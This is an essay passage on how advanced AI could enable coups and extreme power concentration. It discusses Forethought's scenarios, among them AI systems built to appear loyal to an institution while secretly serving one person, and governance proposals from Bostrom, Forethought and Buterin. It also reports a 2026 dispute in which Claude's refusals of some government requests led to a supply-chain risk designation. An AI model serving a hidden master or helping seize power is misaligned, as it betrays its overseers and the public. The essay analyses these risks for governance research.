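Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, think advanced AI could make human cooperation unnecessary. Their *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks such as planning strategy and designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They called such systems much more advanced than anything available in April 2025, but noted that many researchers considered them plausible within five or ten years.

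They identify three risks. One is that leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. At present, even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

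Another risk is that someone could build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly serve one person.

The third risk is exclusive access. If only a handful of people had access to the most capable systems, they could plan better and develop weapons faster than everyone else. Such a group might form inside an AI company after its systems had replaced most of the researchers who now need access. These risks can reinforce each other. For example, a head of state with exclusive access to the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

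Davidson and his colleagues think the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, so the danger exists whether governments or companies control AI. They also think it could happen in an established democracy. Davidson says American soldiers today are strongly loyal to the constitution and expect the same of each other, which makes a military coup very unlikely. If machines replaced those soldiers, their makers and owners would decide whom the machines obeyed.

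A group that wanted to seize power wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

AI would probably make more difference to who can seize and hold power than to whether a ruler already in control can massacre a minority. Browning and Straus found that enough people were willing to kill defenceless minorities, so replacing the killers with machines would remove only a weak check. Soldiers have been a stronger check when leaders ordered them to overthrow a constitution or fire on a large crowd of their fellow citizens.

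Even partial automation could reduce the number of people a ruler needs. In Straus's illustration, about 20,000 people did most of the killing. If machines let each person do the work of ten, 2,000 would be enough, and a ruler could choose them all from his most loyal supporters, as many personalist rulers already do with their bodyguards. Machines could also distance people from the killing. The policemen of Battalion 101 found it easier to guard a cordon than to shoot, and approving a list on a screen might be easier still.

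### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she describes three processes that could reinforce each other. One is deliberate seizure of power, and the other two could happen more gradually.

The first gradual process is economic. People can bargain with governments and employers partly because others need their work, and nobody can confiscate their ability to work. If AI could do every job more cheaply, strikes would lose their force. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues already do. Rich people could also turn money into labour much faster, because copying an AI system takes far less time than hiring and managing thousands of employees.

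The second gradual process affects what people know. Events might move so quickly that people would need AI systems to decide what deserved their attention, and those systems could be biased. Journalists and judges, who do much to check the powerful, might depend on these systems too.

Hadshar imagines a future United States that still holds elections. Party officials use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help choose candidates. Few people have jobs, so voters pick whichever candidate promises the most generous payments. A small group of very rich people decides foreign policy and investment. The public accepts this because it is getting richer.

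Almost everyone would lose power in this future, including many people who are powerful now, so they have good reason to prevent it. Hadshar replies that they might not notice in time, might be busy with a war or mass unemployment, or might accept money in exchange for influence. Her comparison with oil also has limits. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a country's institutions before the money arrives make a large difference.

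This kind of concentration could raise the risk of mass killing even though it would not itself involve killing anyone. It could give a small group control before most people realised they had lost the means to resist.

### How much coercive work machines do

There is no standard measure of how much work machines have taken over from soldiers, police and officials, so the evidence comes from particular systems. In the examples below, machines mostly choose targets, process information or carry weapons, while people still give the orders.

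Armies have gone furthest with drones. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with drones and ground robots and no infantry. Soldiers still steered the machines from a distance, and others had to arm and repair them. Forethought wrote a few months later that all existing military AI was designed to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for obeying the law.

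Software can also reduce the time people spend deciding whether to kill. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a person still had to approve each strike but had little opportunity to object.

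In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, a police computer system combines personal records and surveillance data to flag people as suspicious. According to a leaked government bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and arrested another 706. The system saved the police a lot of investigation, but officers still had to detain the people it flagged, and the camps still needed guards.

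Governments have automated paperwork more fully. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit payments with tax records and demanded repayment, with far fewer checks by staff than before. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably illegal, but ministers and senior officials went ahead. Legal challenges from outside the government eventually ended the scheme.

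None of these systems comes close to the workforce that Forethought describes. Hadshar's argument is about what happens if AI keeps improving. She said in December 2025 that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at that point.

### Objections

AI systems might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. Only about a dozen of Trapp's 500 men accepted his offer before the shooting began, whereas developers could in principle train every copy of a system to refuse such an order. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to follow the law, but they see several problems. Laws can be ambiguous, especially in a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president may each claim to be right. A leader could also use AI to prepare a convincing legal justification, and officials might remove safeguards during a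 war. Some killings are lawful at the time, and others are legalized afterwards, as Hitler's murders of his rivals were in 1934.

Copies of the same system would also tend to respond to an order in the same way. A human army usually contains both people who obey and people who refuse, so an order to kill may meet some resistance, but refusals rarely stop the killing altogether. Depending on how they were trained, identical machines could all refuse, which would prevent the massacre, or all obey.

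Another objection is that physical force still depends on people and supplies. Drones need fuel or electricity, ammunition and spare parts, so workers could stop them by striking at a port or power station. Researchers at Forethought reply that robots could eventually do this work too. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But they acknowledge that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Until then, a group that seized power with machines would still depend on many workers to keep them running. The longer the group's stocks last, the less protection this dependence gives, since a coup may take only a few days.

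Davidson and his colleagues agree that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to equally capable AI. But they expect access to become more unequal because development is getting more expensive, with the largest training run likely to cost over a billion dollars by early 2027. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could also move far ahead of its competitors, and a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons. Strong competition among several companies would reduce the danger.

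Even rivals with good systems might respond too slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) counts a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the main challenges of a period of very rapid change. He points out that people and institutions can't speed up as much as technology. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the talks during the Cuban missile crisis, thought his brother's government would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

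A group could seize power without killing large numbers of people. Forethought says that a coup of this kind could lead to atrocities, but spends little time on how. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control as separate outcomes. It argues that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence, and that people could lose control for good while remaining alive and prosperous. Butcher and colleagues linked successful coups to a fourfold rise in the odds of targeted mass killing. If the risk were 1 per cent without a coup, a rise of that size would bring it to only about 4 per cent.

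AI could still affect the motive. In the earlier example of an oil-rich country, based on the model of Esteban and colleagues, killing the minority could be unprofitable because the rulers would lose the value of its work. If machines did that work, the rulers would lose nothing by killing the minority and would gain its $2 billion share of the oil money. But AI might also make the rulers strong enough to keep all the oil money without killing anyone.

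A ruler who controlled an automated army and faced no rivals would also have little to fear. The Rwandan case suggests that the most dangerous time might be the struggle for control, when a leader has many of the machines but still thinks someone could take them.

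## Should states or firms control the most powerful AI?

If machines could replace soldiers and officials, who controlled the machines would matter a great deal. Some writers want private companies to develop the most powerful AI under government regulation, while others want governments to lead the work. A third group wants to spread power so widely that neither can dominate. All three groups can cite history, but the states and firms of the past acted under conditions that powerful AI might remove.

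### Private companies under state regulation

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a detailed case for private development in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He suggests that one or more companies should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do, and that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, would set safety standards and could block a product or halt development. In return, it would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom thinks the world is already fairly close to this arrangement, and he offers it for comparison with other plans rather than out of strong conviction.

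Bostrom prefers existing property law to a new international agency because courts have tested it for a long time and because rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to defend it. He thinks treaties are less reliable. During the Second World War, the United States agreed to keep sharing nuclear research with Britain after the war, but Congress ended the arrangement in 1946. In 1876 and 1877, American soldiers took the Black Hills, which a treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux.

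The American constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. But Bostrom acknowledges that many Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War. Property law may therefore protect powerful investors well but do little for people the government regards as a threat.

### Two vetoes or one

In Bostrom's model, a risky system developed privately needs the approval of both the company and the government, while one developed in a government project like the one that built the first atomic bombs needs only the government's. When the forum LessWrong republished the paper, Bostrom told readers that private development therefore has two potential veto points and a government project has one.

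The value of a second veto depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose that a company and a government would each wrongly approve 30 per cent of dangerous systems. If they made their mistakes independently, 9 per cent would get past both. If the company approved whatever the government approved, 30 per cent would get through, the same as with the government's veto alone.

American arms manufacturers are private, but they are not very independent of the government. Bostrom notes that the government is their main customer, places its own staff in their factories and can order them to put its contracts first. He expects AI to develop too fast for ordinary regulation, so he suggests that AI companies meet regularly with senior officials, host government representatives, or even form a partnership with the government. Representatives inside a company would learn of dangers sooner, but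 they might also come to share its goals and stop objecting.

A company's veto also covers only its own products. Bostrom points out that if one company declines to build something harmful, a competitor may build it instead. He treats this as a reason for anyone who wants the developer to have real influence to prefer one leading company, or very few. But a single company would be harder for others to check, and he doesn't take a side on how many there should be.

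He warns that secrecy can remove most of the people who might object to a government project. Only a handful of leaders in Congress knew the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died. This is good evidence that a democracy can build a decisive weapon with hardly any democratic oversight. It is weaker evidence for favoring private development, because companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran some of the project's main plants and kept its secrets too.

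### Comparing inequality

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would spread influence more evenly than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

Americans make up about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they all had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient for worldwide ownership of the project would be about 0.96, compared with Bostrom's estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. The coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve showing what share the poorest part of the population owns. Here the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1, so B is the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021.

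The ranking changes if one looks only at the people with the most influence.

| | American government project | Worldwide share ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.96 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Share held by the top 1% of the world's people | 24% | Roughly half or more |

If Americans controlled the government project equally, which Bostrom calls an optimistic assumption, 1 per cent of the world's people would hold at most 24 per cent of the stakes. The richest 1 per cent own almost half of all wealth, and Bostrom thinks shares are even more concentrated. Share ownership therefore gives a small group more of the total, though it includes more countries.

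Voting rights could concentrate control further. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a second class, which might go to founders, carries 1,000. Founders who held just 1 per cent of the company's shares, all in the second class, would have 91 per cent of the votes if all other shares were ordinary. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely spread, but investors often accept weak voting rights in a company they expect to make them rich.

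A stock-market listing is therefore only part of what he proposes. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, raised $81.3 billion when it joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The listing lets many more people share in its profits, but whether they can influence its decisions depends on the votes their shares carry.

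### Do company leaders abuse their positions more than officials do?

One LessWrong reader objected that people who run a company can use it for their own benefit even when its shares are widely held, and that the profit motive can corrupt managers, as in the tobacco industry. Bostrom replied that government officials, university heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think company leaders are worse. The reader suggested looking at measures of corruption. Bostrom doubted that academic research would help much, and thought the answer might depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge.

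History doesn't clearly favour either side. American tobacco executives deceived the public for profit, and Dutch officials on Java squeezed villagers for a share of the crop. Trust in particular people is also a poor basis for a lasting arrangement, because a company can appoint a new chief executive and voters can elect a very different president.

### Government leadership

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) presents a case for government leadership in one scenario. If AI rapidly improved itself, the first project to build AGI might get so far ahead that it could automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country. It would then effectively be a world government. Forethought holds its conclusions weakly and says other considerations could outweigh them.

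Forethought argues that a company's AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or simply ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would in effect govern everyone else. In Forethought's view, nobody designed corporate governance to hold political power or has tested whether it can.

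Company-states such as the English East India Company arguably tested corporate rule. Votes by the Company's shareholders did little for the people of Bengal, who had no say in it. This history supports Forethought's distrust of corporate rule more strongly than the claim that nobody has tried it.

Forethought also considers governments more legitimate. Voters can remove an elected government, and most citizens accept its right to make laws, whereas people outside a company have no vote on its directors. This is a good reason to let a democracy make decisions for its own citizens, but it is less convincing when the decisions affect the whole world. A purely American project would leave 95.8 per cent of people without a vote, and elected governments have sometimes killed large numbers of people who couldn't vote for them.

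Partly to reduce this danger, Forethought recommends a coalition of democracies. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The members would have to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would not violate their sovereignty.

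Forethought doesn't favour including every country at first, because it thinks the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power and that a smaller coalition would achieve most of the gain in representation. It calculates that going from one ruler to 100 million people with a say is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to 8 billion adds only about two more. But people outside the coalition might not be reassured, since they would depend on promises they couldn't enforce.

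Forethought concedes that a private company is the developer least likely to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more armed force, can monitor the company and can take it over by force if necessary. A government project would face no stronger force at home, though other countries might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make computer chips. Private development therefore looks safer if the state can reliably restrain the company, but Forethought's objections to corporate rule become much more serious if it can't.

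Forethought also expects that a government would intervene once a company came close to AGI. Officials would then set up a government project anyway, but in a hurry and without other countries.

### Preventing either side from dominating

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears both powerful governments and powerful companies. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, he argues that they should check each other and not merge. The history of cooperation between states and firms gives this view some support. IG Farben could work prisoners to death because the SS supplied and guarded them, and in the Congo, Leopold controlled both the state and the largest rubber companies.

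Buterin thinks large organisations used to lose some of their advantage as they grew, because they became clumsy and their knowledge spread as employees left and competitors copied them. Automation now lets an organisation expand without hiring and managing as many people. Millions of people can also use a company's software without being able to see or change how it works.

His remedy is to spread technology. Governments could require common technical standards, as the European Union has done for phone chargers, or stop employers from forbidding staff to join a competitor. They could tax products more heavily when the manufacturer keeps the technology to itself. Programmers could build tools that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, so that users could escape the company's control without leaving the service.

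Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that "no one entity should be in charge", whether a government, a company that considers itself safety-conscious, or an AI system. The writer expects this to be hard to achieve, because more capable AI has needed ever larger data centres that few organisations can afford.

A serious objection to spreading powerful AI is that more people could use it to cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a disease. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is then about 1 per cent with 10 such organisations and about 63 per cent with 1,000. People persuaded by this argument may prefer a single careful developer, even though that would concentrate power.

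Buterin accepts that the danger is real, but replies that people should develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology and share it openly, an approach he calls d/acc. Better air filters and early detection of new diseases would protect people from an outbreak no matter who started it, and more secure software would protect them from hackers. In the example, defences that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would bring the risk with 1,000 organisations back down to about 1 per cent. But nobody knows whether defences that good are possible or would be ready in time.

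The historical evidence supports checks on power more clearly than it supports spreading the means of violence. Parties, courts and parliaments that can block a leader seem to reduce killing. But where the police and army are weak, rebels and militias may find it easier to start killing. Widely available AI would probably make people safer if it mainly helped them check those in power, as a free press does, but it might not if it mainly gave them the means of violence, as a private army would.

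### Records made under restraint

The record of ordinary firms is reassuring only about firms that a state can still punish. Tobacco companies caused enormous harm, but none of them had an army, and they eventually had to obey the courts. If an AI company could defeat the police and ignore the courts, the state could no longer restrain it. The closest precedents are the company-states and the Peruvian Amazon Company, and the worst of those killed or drove out most of the people in their way.

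These precedents are weak evidence of how an AI company would act, because there are few of them and the companies' directors ruled people they regarded as inferior, who lived far from the shareholders. An AI company's employees and customers might live in the same cities as the people it came to control, and so might object more strongly to mistreatment. But their objections would matter less if the company no longer needed its employees.

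Some of the protections in Bostrom's plan could weaken the restraint that a firm's good record depends on. To discourage the host government from seizing a company, he suggests placing data centres abroad and giving foreign countries a way to switch them off. If nine countries each held a key and the data centres ran only while at least four sent regular approval, any six countries could shut them down by refusing, but no single country could. This would help foreign investors enforce their rights, but it would also make it harder for the host government to take control of a company that had become dangerous, unless enough of the other countries helped.

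Democracies also acquired their good record while their leaders needed citizens to fight, work and pay taxes. If AI removed that need, elections would have to protect people without that added restraint on leaders. The record of democracies would then be a less reliable guide to their future behaviour, just as the record of shops and factories is a poor guide to how a company with an army would behave.

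Governments with large oil revenues depend less on taxing citizens, so they offer an imperfect comparison. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found that growing income from oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

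Several Gulf monarchies take little tax from their citizens but have not massacred them, so a government that doesn't depend on taxes won't necessarily kill its people. But those rulers still need people to serve in their armies and police, and most of them rely on foreign protection. Every government so far has needed its citizens' taxes, their obedience, or both.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

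In July 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

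The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. It made two designations, each under a different law. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

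The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's warning that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department argued that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found this concern reasonable and did not require evidence of hostile intent. The Pentagon therefore treats a company's ability to refuse as a danger, while Bostrom regards it as a safeguard.

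The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but don't elect Anthropic's directors. A company that can forbid a weapon it considers unsafe could also forbid something the public wants its army to do. However, a limit of "all lawful purposes" protects people only as well as the law does, and governments can change the law or interpret it in their own favour.

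Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the department had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards. They also said that no company could keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic also requested a rehearing, claiming that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

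On 18 November, the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit to refuse Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

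Anthropic's refusal had limited practical effect. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, so Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons but couldn't stop the department from using another company's model. Anthropic also didn't fully control the military's use of Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

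Anthropic says the refusal has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed the figure. Other companies may therefore hesitate to refuse similar requests, which would make the second veto in Bostrom's model weaker in practice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls and teams to monitor their most advanced models, work with outside auditors, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary. An executive order he signed that day mainly directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order places no obligations on private parties.

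The law firm adds that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. For example, if a model harmed someone, the victim's lawyers might argue that a careful company would have hired an auditor. That could give the accord some legal influence, but only after the harm was done.

In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the force's task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. Officials with that task may be reluctant to slow an American company, even one that has broken its promises.

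Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have board committees review compliance by then.

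These dates help outsiders notice if a company does nothing. But each company hires its own auditor, and a board committee can protect the public only if the rest of the company accepts its findings.

### What a binding law lets the government refuse

The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which does bind companies. It lets federal agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and from their contractors' supply chains. The agency has to identify a national security risk, and a court can overturn an unreasonable decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who still rely on Anthropic's models could break their contracts or face disruption.

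The law covers what the government and its contractors use. It doesn't let officials force Anthropic to change Claude or to stop selling it to the public. The government has other powers over sales abroad. In June 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later.

| Arrangement | What the company can refuse | What the government can refuse | Main limit |
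|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract | Uses of its own model that it considers unsafe or wrong | To buy the model | The department can buy from a competitor |
| White House accord | Any of the commitments, because they are voluntary | Nothing new | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Supply-chain law of 2018 | Nothing, but it can sue | Use of the product in its own systems and its contractors' work for it | Courts can overturn an unreasonable decision |

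None of these arrangements lets officials stop a company from using a powerful model internally before selling it. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought think a small group inside an AI company could gain exclusive access at that stage.
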